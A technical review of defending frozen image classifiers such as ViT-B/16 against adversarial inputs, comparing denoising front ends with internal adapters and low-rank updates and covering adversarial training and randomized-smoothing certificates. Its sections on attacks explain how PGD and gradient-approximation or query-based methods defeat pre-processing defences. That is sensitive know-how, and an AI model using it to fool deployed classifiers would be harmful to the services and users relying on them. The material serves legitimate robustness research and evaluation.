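# Denoising Front Ends and Internal Adapters for Making Frozen Models Robust

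## Frozen models and the two places to add trainable parameters

Denoising front ends and internal adapters are two ways to protect a pretrained image classifier, called the frozen backbone, against adversarial inputs without changing its weights. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered, usually by less than a person would notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. A front end is a separate network that turns each image into a cleaner one before it reaches the classifier. An internal adapter is a small set of new trainable weights inside the classifier. Researchers have tested both methods almost entirely on image classification, often with different attacks and measures of success, so comparing them takes care.

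### Why leave a classifier frozen

The plainest reason to freeze a model is the compute needed to train it. A typical backbone is the vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) report that pre-training their largest ViT took about 2,500 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. They published pretrained models that users can download, but retraining one for robustness still takes substantial compute. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from a pretrained model and needed 207 hours on four graphics cards to update all the weights of a much smaller ViT on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

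One checkpoint also tends to serve many tasks. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, considered cloud services that receive a stream of new tasks from customers, and noted that a model whose shared weights stay fixed cannot forget earlier tasks. Freezing also saves storage. A checkpoint of the language model GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, calculated that a hundred separately fine-tuned copies would take about 35 terabytes, while one frozen copy with a hundred small add-ons would take 354 gigabytes.

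Some users cannot retrain the model they rely on. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the customer of a commercial image-recognition service, who can send images and read labels but has no access to the weights. It adds that the company itself may not want to validate and maintain a second, robust model beside the ordinary one.

Freezing a model preserves both its accuracy and its vulnerability to small changes in its input. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on images from a dataset but does not constrain how the model behaves on slightly altered versions of them. A ViT-Base that Yuan and colleagues trained this way correctly labelled 98.65% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but 0% once an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 85.79% to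 0% in the same comparison.

### Threat models, attacks and adversarial training

Every robustness figure depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change the image. We write the image as x, with colour values between 0 and 1, and the change as δ. Under the ℓ∞ threat model with budget ε, the attacker may change every colour value by at most ε. Under the ℓ2 threat model, the limit applies to the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

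The two budgets are not interchangeable, and the gap between them grows with image size. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value moves by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 12. Protection against every change of ℓ2 length 0.5, however, guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of only about a third of one colour step. A model can therefore do respectably under one budget and still have shown almost no robustness under the other.

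Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the ℓ∞ case as a repeated step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

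L is the model's loss on the true label y, and its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓ L, gives the direction to move each colour value to increase that loss. The attacker moves every value by the step size α in that direction. Π then limits each value to within ε of its original. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, ran 20 or 100 steps with α = 1/255 and ε = 8/255. The attack needs gradients through everything between the image and the loss, so a fair test of a classifier with a front end differentiates through both networks.

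Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence came from fairly small image sets, and the conjecture does not cover models whose gradients are uninformative.

Their defence follows from the attack. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

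minimise over θ:  E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of changes that the threat model allows and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the images PGD has just produced. This is expensive because every weight update has to wait for an attack; with ten PGD steps per update, training takes roughly eleven forward and backward passes where it would normally take one.

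With a frozen backbone, training minimizes the same objective, but only over the new weights in the front end or the adapters. Training only these weights may not be enough to make the model robust, since Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

### Both constructions on one ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of ViT with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, maps each to a vector of 768 numbers, and adds one extra vector whose final state determines the label. Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer has a self-attention block, which mixes information between patches, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each vector separately. Both blocks add their output to their input. We call the whole network f.

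A front end g changes none of this. It takes an image of 150,528 values and returns one of the same size, so the deployed model is f(g(x)). In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) built g as a U-shaped convolutional network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. This makes it easy for g to leave a clean image almost unchanged, because the correct estimate for a clean image is zero.

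A bottleneck adapter works on the vectors between the layers. If h is such a vector, the adapter replaces it with

h + up( nonlinearity( down(h) ) )

where "down" is a matrix that compresses the 768 numbers to, say, 64, and "up" is a matrix that expands them back. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each transformer layer, one after the attention block and one after the MLP, just before the block's output rejoins its input. They started the matrices near zero, so that the adapter at first returned h almost unchanged, and reported that training could fail when the start strayed too far from this. Other placements exist: *AdaptFormer* (2022) runs the bottleneck alongside the frozen MLP and adds the two results. "Frozen" is also a little loose in the original recipe, since Houlsby and colleagues trained new layer-normalization parameters (which rescale the vectors) and a new final classification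 layer as well.

A low-rank update, usually known by the name LoRA, changes a matrix rather than a vector. Where the backbone computes W₀x, with x now the input to that one layer, the adapted model computes

(W₀ + BA)x

with W₀ frozen and only B and A trainable. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 2, B is 768 × 2 and A is 2 × 768, so 3,072 trainable numbers stand in for 589,824. Hu and colleagues set B to zero at the start, which makes the adapted model exactly equal to the original before training. Afterwards one can add BA into W₀ and run a network of the original shape, or subtract it again to recover the original weights. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, tried both kinds of module on a ViT-B/16, with rank-2 updates on the query and value matrices of every attention block. The version that Yuan and colleagues propose reaches further, into the patch embedding, the MLPs and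 the classification head, and puts a trainable normalization step before BA; that step rules out the merge.

The word "adapter" itself varies. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, applies it to the whole family, low-rank updates included.

| Construction | Trainable weights | Access during training | Access in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, f(g(x)) | All of g | None, or gradients through f or a substitute for it, depending on the training signal | Send an image, read a label |
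| Bottleneck adapter | "Down" and "up", often also layer normalization and the final layer | The weights of f and gradients at its inner layers | Run a modified copy of f |
| Low-rank update | A and B | The weights of f and gradients at its inner matrices | Run a modified copy of f |

The constructions in the table differ most in the access they require. A customer of a closed service can use a front end but not an adapter. Fu and Wang offer a variant for closed models, but it replaces the internal modules with a trainable auxiliary network in front of the backbone. This network produces a pattern that is added to the image before it reaches the classifier. Its training uses gradients estimated from the classifier's responses to random trial changes.

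### Four training signals

How to train the new weights is a separate choice from where to put them. The simplest training signal is pixel reconstruction, which adds noise to a clean image, passes it through the front end, and penalises the difference between the output and the original. Salman and colleagues used mean squared error and Gaussian noise. Pixel reconstruction needs neither labels nor a classifier.

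Training a denoiser on pixel error also aims at the wrong target, because pixel error can be a poor guide to what the backbone will do. A result from Liao and colleagues illustrates this. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, with changes of up to 16 colour steps. Their U-shaped denoiser, trained on pixel error, cut the average pixel distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, against 14.4% with no defence. A cruder denoiser that left more than twice the pixel error (0.0360) reached 36.7%. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the small perturbation that survives denoising, which grows from layer to layer inside the classifier. The attacks took no account of the denoiser, so the figures are weak evidence about real security.

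A denoiser can also be trained to match the backbone's outputs or features. Liao and colleagues penalised the difference between the classifier's activations on the denoised image and on the clean one, using either the last convolutional layer or the logits (the class scores before they become probabilities). Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser so that the classifier's prediction on the denoised image matched its prediction on the clean image. Both methods need gradients through the backbone but no human labels. For closed models, Salman and colleagues took the gradients from substitute classifiers instead. Their denoisers trained to match predictions left odd visible artefacts but gave better certified results than those trained on pixels alone.

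When labels are available, one can skip the matching and train directly on classification loss. Fu and Wang add Gaussian noise to the image, run the adapted ViT, and adjust the adapters to raise the probability of the true label. Salman and colleagues also tried training their denoisers with true labels.

The remaining signal is label loss on adversarial inputs, which is adversarial training with the backbone held fixed. Yuan and colleagues attack the adapted model with ten steps of PGD during training and train only on the attacked images. Liao and colleagues trained a front-end denoiser in a similar way, but with a weaker inner step. They generated 210,000 adversarial images in advance by attacking ordinary pretrained classifiers, then trained the denoiser on that fixed set. Training never included attacks on the denoiser and backbone together, so it did not solve the min-max problem for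 the model that would be deployed.

Of the four training signals, only pixel reconstruction needs no backbone, and strictly only when the corruption is random noise. Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained denoiser used the same set of adversarial images, so its training data already depended on particular classifiers. An internal adapter cannot use a backbone-free signal, because its output is a hidden vector that has meaning only inside one particular network. This complicates any comparison between the two placements. If a denoiser trained on pixels does worse than an adapter trained on labels, the result might be due to where the new weights sit or to what they were trained on, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

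### Lower and upper bounds on robustness

The quantity everyone would like to know is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a network the size of a ViT nobody can check every change, so researchers approach the number from two sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the model may also be robust on images where the proof technique is too weak to show it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an image that survives one attack may be misclassified under a stronger one. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, uses accuracy under the PGD attack as an upper bound on what any certificate could reach. The bounds are reversed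 for papers that measure loss instead of accuracy. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate gives an upper bound.

A model looks less robust than it is when its certificate is weak, and more robust than it is when the attack used to test it is weak. Some defences weaken attacks without removing the adversarial inputs, for example by making the gradients misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence and have access to all of it.

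A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness and an attack gives an upper bound, but the published results for frozen backbones rarely provide both for the same model and the same kind of attacker. The certificates of Salman and colleagues and of Fu and Wang cover ℓ2 changes and apply to a classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image. Yuan and colleagues instead use ℓ∞ changes to attack a single pass through the network.

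## The argument that a front end is only extra layers

A classifier with a denoiser in front of it is still one neural network. An image goes in and a label comes out, and an attacker who can compute gradients has no reason to care that different people trained the two halves. Researchers have used this observation against front ends since at least 2014. With g for the front end and f for the frozen backbone, the argument goes like this:

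1. The defender deploys a single function, h(x) = f(g(x)), the composed network.
2. A white-box attacker, who knows every weight, looks for an image that raises the loss of h. The chain rule gives the gradient through g.
3. Robustness therefore belongs to h. If g cleans up attacks that someone made against f alone, that proves nothing about h.
4. Training g on attacks against h is adversarial training of h with all but its first layers frozen. Front ends and internal adapters then differ in where the trained weights sit.

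(The letter h stood for a hidden vector in the description of adapters. From here on it means the composed network.)

### Published versions

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) found that a denoising network removed most adversarial noise, but that the denoiser and classifier together could be fooled by even smaller changes to the input than the classifier alone. They concluded from this that an attacker can backpropagate the error through any pre-processing and find new adversarial inputs.

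Taken literally, that conclusion is trivial, because every classifier has adversarial inputs if the change may be large enough, as Gu and Rigazio point out. The important quantity is the size of the change an attacker needs. It can't be found by reasoning about composition, so it has to be measured on h.

Later work supplied the other steps of the argument. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write a class of defences as f(g(x)) and note that when g is smooth, gradients through the combined network are often enough to defeat the defence. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) call the combined network the "full model". They distinguish oblivious adversarial examples, which an attacker computes against f alone, from full ones, which the attacker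 computes against the full model. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) do literally what the claim about training describes. They write the frozen backbone and its front end as one composite function and run ordinary adversarial training, updating only the front end's weights.

The gradient in question is

∇ₓ L(h(x), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

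where J_g(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The right-hand factor is what an ordinary attack on the bare classifier would compute at the denoised image. Multiplying by J_g(x)ᵀ turns it into a direction for the image that the attacker actually controls. Standard software does this automatically, and Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, needed nothing more than unmodified PGD on the whole pipeline to break the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. The attacker does not even have to understand g. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point about cropping and rescaling: access to the transformation is enough.

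### The linear case is exact

For one kind of front end, the claim that only the location of the weights differs is an identity. Let g change the image linearly, g(x) = (I + UVᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix and U and V are thin matrices with r columns each. If the first layer of the backbone multiplies its input by W₀, then

W₀(I + UVᵀ) = W₀ + (W₀U)Vᵀ

The right-hand side is a low-rank update with B = W₀U and A = Vᵀ. A linear front end of rank r is therefore a first-layer update of rank at most r. The two models give the same output and gradient on every image, so they have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy under any attack.

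The converse requires a U with W₀U = B for a given update BA, and one exists when the columns of B lie in the column space of W₀. This means the update must change the layer's output only in directions that some input could have produced. The condition fails, for example, if the first layer copies a single number x into two hidden units, giving (x, x), and the update adds (x, −x), giving (2x, 0). No front end, linear or nonlinear, can reproduce this update, because whatever number z it passes on, the hidden units receive (z, z).

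In ViT-B/16, the first layer, the patch embedding, uses a square matrix that maps the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values in each patch to a vector of length 768. If this matrix is invertible, its column space is the whole output space, and each low-rank update to it is equivalent to a linear front end that applies the same correction to every patch. If the matrix is only barely invertible, the front end may need very large entries to match a modest update. A linear front end that works on the whole image can also mix one patch with another, which no update to the shared patch matrix can do.

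Adding the same pattern p to every image has the same effect as changing only the first layer's biases, because W₀(x + p) = W₀x + W₀p. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses this fact in a proof that we discuss below.

The identity does not extend to the systems people test, because real denoisers are nonlinear and most adapters sit behind several nonlinear layers. It still rules out a general claim that one placement is inherently safer than the other, because that claim would also have to hold in the linear case.

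### A classifier with two features

A linear backbone with two features illustrates what the identity means for robustness. It computes the score w·x with w = (1, 10) and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input x = (1, 0.1) is positive and scores 1 + 1 = 2. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε(1 + 10) = 11ε, so ε = 2/11, about 0.18, is enough to bring the score to zero and change the prediction.

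A front end that sets the second feature to zero lowers the score to 1. The attacker can then influence the score only through the first feature, and needs a change of 1 to bring the score to zero. The low-rank update (0, −10) has exactly the same effect from inside the model, since w + (0, −10) = (1, 0). In the notation above, U = (0, −1)ᵀ and V = (0, 1)ᵀ.

Robustness at this input has increased more than fivefold against an attacker with full knowledge. However, both defended versions misclassify another positive input, (−0.1, 0.1), with a score of −0.1. The original model classified it correctly, with a score of −0.1 + 1 = +0.9. The second feature was fragile but also informative, so discarding it reduces clean accuracy by the same amount wherever it is discarded.

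The same backbone shows why success against attacks on f is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose a front end keeps the first feature and replaces the second with 1.1x₁ − 10x₂, which leaves the clean input (1, 0.1) unchanged. An attacker who ignores the front end and lowers both features by 0.2 reaches (0.8, −0.1). The bare backbone scores this input at −0.2, but with the front end the score is 19.6, so the defence appears very effective. However, the composed network computes 12x₁ − 100x₂. An attacker who knows this can lower x₁ and raise x₂, and needs to change each by only 2/112 to bring the score to zero.

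| Model | Weights of the composed network | Score at (1, 0.1) | Smallest ℓ∞ change that removes it | Score at (−0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | (1, 10) | 2 | 0.18 | +0.9 |
| Front end that zeroes x₂, or update (0, −10) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Front end 1.1x₁ − 10x₂, or update (11, −110) | (12, −100) | 2 | 0.018 | −11.2 |

So a front end can make the composed network ten times less robust even while it cleans up every attack aimed at the backbone. Zhou and colleagues report a similar effect in practice: denoisers trained on oblivious examples can lower the white-box robustness of a classifier that was already adversarially trained.

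### What each placement can express

In the nonlinear case, a front end and an adapter can implement different functions. A front end has to output an image, which limits the backbone to hidden states that some image produces, even though the output has as many numbers as the input. An adapter can move hidden vectors outside that set, as in the (2x, 0) example.

A front end also acts first, and later layers cannot recover what it discards. Kratsios and Bilokopytov (2020) prove a precise version of this in *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation*. Suppose a fixed continuous map feeds into a trainable network that could approximate any continuous function on its own. The combination can still do so if and only if the fixed map is injective, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The front end that zeroes x₂ is not injective. It maps (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −5) to the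 same point, so no layer behind it, however large, can label them differently.

Adapters face this limit as well. For an adapter in the eighth layer of a ViT, the fixed map is the seven frozen layers below it, and the adapter cannot separate inputs that those layers have merged. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that if the first layer of a network has random frozen weights, then almost surely no tuning of the later layers makes the network equal to a given one-layer target. Their result concerns exact equality in a network whose layers are no wider than its input, so it does not show in general that trained weights should go as early as possible, which is where a front end puts them. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion about approximation, that freezing the lower layers, even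 at random values, does not necessarily reduce what a network can represent. Injectivity probably explains most of the difference. A layer of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative) merges many inputs if it is narrow but can keep them distinct if it is wide enough.

In principle, a front end g can make a frozen backbone f as robust as any classifier r with the same classes. Suppose that for each class k there is a typical image pₖ that f labels k, and that g runs r on the input and outputs the typical image of the class r picks. Then f(g(x)) = r(x) for every x, but g does all the classifying and f only maps each typical image to its label.

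Kratsios and Bilokopytov give the general form of this trick, in which a trainable network feeds into a fixed "readout". The combination can still approximate any continuous function if the readout has a continuous right-inverse, meaning a continuous map s that takes each output v to an input s(v) that produces it. To imitate a target function t, the front end only has to approximate s(t(x)). The theorem adds conditions on the range of the readout and its boundary, and it lets the front end output any vector, whereas real images have colour values between 0 and 1. A given ViT may not meet all these conditions, but the construction with typical images needs only one correctly labelled image per class.

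The frozen backbone therefore sets no upper limit on robustness. This is of little practical help, because a front end that contains a robust classifier saves nothing compared with deploying that classifier directly. It is more useful to ask what a small front end can do by relying on the backbone, and that depends heavily on the backbone's weights.

Englert and Lazić study nearly the smallest possible front end, the constant pattern p. They use it for adversarial reprogramming, which means repurposing a fixed network for a new task by manipulating its input. Their network is a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, and their task has two classes at opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube, with noise flipping some of the coordinates. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights and the network has no more hidden units than input values, they can choose p to give the biases Wp any values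 they want. They leave alone the hidden units that help with the new task and give the unhelpful ones a large negative bias, which mostly silences them. For large enough inputs, and within limits on the difficulty of the task, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

Englert and Lazić also prove that training can take this power away. On certain well-separated datasets, it drives every hidden unit towards one of two directions or to zero, which leaves a constant pattern almost nothing to select from. For a large family of the same cube tasks, accuracy then falls towards chance no matter which p is used. A front end that adapts to each image is much stronger than a constant pattern, but what a weak one can do still depends on what the backbone has kept.

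Zeng and Lee first consider low-rank updates to purely linear networks. The ranks of the updates add up across layers, so rank-2 updates to twelve layers can do what a single rank-24 update could do to the product of the layers' weight matrices. They show that if the combined rank is k, the lowest achievable error equals the (k+1)th largest singular value of the difference between the target and the frozen network.

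Zeng and Lee prove that low-rank updates and new biases can turn a frozen random ReLU network into any target network of the same width if the rank is at least the width divided by the ratio of the frozen network's depth to the target's. For width 768 and a frozen network twelve times as deep as the target, that rank is 64. There are then about twice as many trainable weights as weights in the target, so the frozen network contributes very little.

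The proof sets the biases so high that most of the ReLU units never switch off, which makes the frozen layers behave linearly, and then it overwrites the linear map. Like the front end that outputs typical images, this construction proves that the backbone is no obstacle by making it irrelevant. For transformers, Zeng and Lee find that a rank of half the embedding size suffices. That would be 384 for ViT-B/16, although their transformer lacks the skip connections that a ViT has. Fu and Wang used rank 2. Zeng and Lee's results allow a lower rank when the frozen network is already close to the target, which is presumably why small adapters work.

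All of these are existence results. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave out optimization and generalization, and none of the theorems gives a reason to expect PGD training to find the weights they prove exist. At the sizes people use, there is no theoretical reason to prefer either placement.

### A secret front end

The argument assumes that the attacker can differentiate through g, so one defense is to deny that access. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the pre-processing layer in obfuscated logic and locking it with a key, optionally a different one for each pre-processing function. The attacker may know everything else about the classifier but cannot inspect or query the layer.

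Athalye and Carlini reject the weakest form of this defence, security against an attacker who does not know that a front end exists. They had defined that attacker in earlier work only to show that some defences fail even then. A serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, and even under the usual black-box threat model, the attacker knows that one is in place but not its parameters. They add that, in their experience, schemes that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones as well, though this does not prove that any particular keyed design would fail.

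More important, keeping g secret does not prevent access to h, because anyone who can use the service can submit images to the composed network and read the result. If the service returns class scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient that the chain rule would have given by raising and lowering a pixel value and comparing the losses. Doing this for every pixel value in a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 301,000 queries per step, so Boytsov and colleagues, who use this kind of attack, change blocks of pixels together. Secrecy makes an attack harder, which may be worthwhile for some services. But a defender can keep a low-rank update secret just as easily as a denoiser, so secrecy is no reason to prefer the front end.

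### A front end without useful gradients

Some front ends have no usable derivative. JPEG compression is the standard example, and rounding is the simplest. Suppose a front end rounds both features of the toy classifier to the nearest 0.1. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the loss is flat and PGD never moves the input. But rounding also makes the model slightly less robust. An attacker who lowers both features by 0.16 changes (1, 0.1) to (0.84, −0.06), which rounds to (0.8, −0.1) and scores −0.2. The bare backbone would have still classified this input correctly, with a score of 0.24.

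Athalye and colleagues supply the standard remedy. A front end that feeds a frozen classifier usually returns something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, so its derivative should be roughly that of the identity. The attacker runs the real front end on the forward pass and skips it on the backward pass:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In the toy case this gives the gradient (1, 10) at every point, and PGD moves directly to the adversarial input. When the identity approximates g poorly, the attacker can use any differentiable function that approximates it better, again only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

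Front ends that run an optimization loop are a separate case, because gradients through many repeated steps tend to explode or vanish. If the loop projects each image onto some set of "natural" images, the attacker can avoid computing gradients through it by searching directly among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

Defenders can respond by making the approximation fail. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes front ends that deliberately avoid g(x) ≈ x. This hinders the attacker, but it also makes the defender's task harder, because the frozen classifier must still recognize the front end's output. It makes the evaluation less trustworthy too. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) compared approximate gradients with exact ones on a defence made of many image transformations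 and found that exact gradients gave stronger attacks, so earlier results with approximations had been too optimistic. When attacks fail against a front end that resists approximation, the front end may be robust, or the attacks may be too weak.

Differentiability does not guarantee a useful gradient either. Boytsov and colleagues trained a fully differentiable denoiser whose gradients still misled standard attacks. The argument's second step therefore holds only in the sense that the attacker may attack h by any means, including the chain rule, which sometimes works poorly.

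### A random front end

If g makes a fresh random choice for each image, then f(g(x)) is no longer a function, and the claim that the defender deploys a single network seems to fail at the outset. *Stochastic Security* (2020) contains a neat answer, although it proposes a random defence of its own. Write T(x) for the random output of the front end and average the classifier's scores over it:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

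F is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and the argument applies to it unchanged. Its gradient is the average of the gradients over the random draws, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling. Athalye and colleagues use this method and assume the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the particular draw. *Stochastic Security* requires enough samples for both the attack and the defense, because an attack that succeeds against a few draws may fail against the true average.

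Randomness mostly seems not to make the averaged classifier harder to attack. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, report that most such defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. In slides on the work, Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. The classifier must give consistent answers across the random transformations to stay accurate, but the more consistent its answers are, the less the randomness can disturb an attack. According to the slides, random defences do still make black-box attacks harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from its own re-evaluations, finding that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it has a principled role in it.

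*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tests most directly whether randomness makes a defence robust. It builds deterministic versions of three randomized defences, including randomized smoothing and one that purifies images with a diffusion model (a generative network that removes noise step by step). These versions are about as robust under PGD as the originals, so any resistance the defences had to PGD came from something other than randomness. Randomness can also help an attacker who can retry. If an image fools the defence on 5% of random draws, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 92%. Randomized smoothing differs from other randomized defences in having a certificate, a proof about its majority vote over noisy copies.

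### How far the argument reaches

The claim about training needs the most qualification. It holds when the front end trains on attacks against h. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) goes further and treats changes at the input, intermediate representations and output of a fixed network as one family. But training a front end to reconstruct pixels involves no adversarial training of h. Even Zhou and colleagues, who do train on full adversarial examples, add a pixel loss so that the same front end will suit other classifiers. Someone simply training the first layers of h would have no reason to add that loss. It keeps g a separate part, which is much of a front end's appeal.

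Gu and Rigazio concluded that robust networks need end-to-end training, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They suspected that their autoencoder failed because it was trained without knowledge of the classification task. A defender can correct this by backpropagating the classification loss through the frozen backbone into g, which carries the training signal end to end without updating the backbone's weights.

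Being only extra layers doesn't count against a front end either. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues consists only of layers, and an attacker can use all of its gradients, but it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 in the tests of Athalye and colleagues. The toy front end that zeroed a feature also withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it. The argument does show that a front end should be evaluated by attacking the composed network with full knowledge of both parts, and the same rule applies to a backbone with internal adapters. It doesn't show how robust a front end or an adapted backbone will be.

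## Certified tests of denoising front ends

Certificates for denoising front ends come from randomized smoothing and guarantee that no input change within a stated radius alters the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and proved the radius that later work still uses.

### From noisy votes to a radius

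Randomized smoothing turns a classifier h into a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image x and adds fresh Gaussian noise η to each, which means an independent random number with standard deviation σ for every colour value. The smoothed classifier H returns the label that h gives most often:

H(x) = the label c with the largest P( h(x + η) = c ),  η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose h gives the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that H then returns the same label for every image x + δ with an ℓ2 change δ shorter than

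R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A fraction p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

The proof bounds how many votes an attacker can change. Adding δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the old cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The winning label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, a change of length 0.4 can cut the winning share from 90% to about 68% at worst, and a change must have length at least 0.64 to cut it to 50%. Since this classifier does lose that many votes, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. A real network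 is rarely the worst case, so H may well withstand changes larger than R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

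Sampling more copies increases the certified radius even when the same share of them agree. At σ = 0.5, if 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only about 0.78 and the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 0.63. The number of copies also limits the largest certifiable radius, because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p. That limit is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

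### A certificate for the composed network

The theorem assumes nothing about the network h, which can be any size, discontinuous or random, and can combine parts from different companies. A defender can therefore accept the extra-layers argument in full, treat the denoiser g and classifier f as a single network h(x) = f(g(x)), and certify h. Salman and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, not the pretrained classifier alone.

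The proof doesn't involve gradients, so misleading gradients, which make attack results hard to trust, don't affect the certified radius. The attacker may know σ and every weight in g and f, and may use unlimited computation to choose δ. But they must submit the image before the defender draws the noise, and δ cannot take more votes from the winning label than it would with the flat-boundary classifier.

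Denoised smoothing differs from the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which Athalye and Carlini broke with ordinary PGD, mainly in what the denoiser has to remove. The earlier denoiser had to remove whatever the attacker had added, while the one in denoised smoothing only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so a service that runs the same denoiser and classifier once per image, without either, has no guarantee.

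For a linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing changes no labels and that the certified radius equals the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. The two-feature backbone used earlier, with weights (1, 10), therefore has a radius of 0.20 at the input (1, 0.1). Zeroing the second feature raises the radius to 1.0, whether a front end or a low-rank update does it. The front end that replaces the second feature with 1.1x₁ − 10x₂ stopped attacks that targeted only the backbone, but its certified radius is 0.02, so the weakness can be found without designing the right attack.

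A backbone with internal adapters can therefore be certified just as a front end can. The radius comes from the same formula in both cases, so the comparison depends only on how high each method can raise p.

### Why an ordinary classifier needs the denoiser

For an ordinary classifier, p is usually far too low. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, which is about 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The noise has to be much larger than the adversarial change to drown it out, but it also obscures much of the picture. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, the distributions of noisy and natural images hardly overlap, so ordinary training data contains nothing like the inputs the classifier now has to label.

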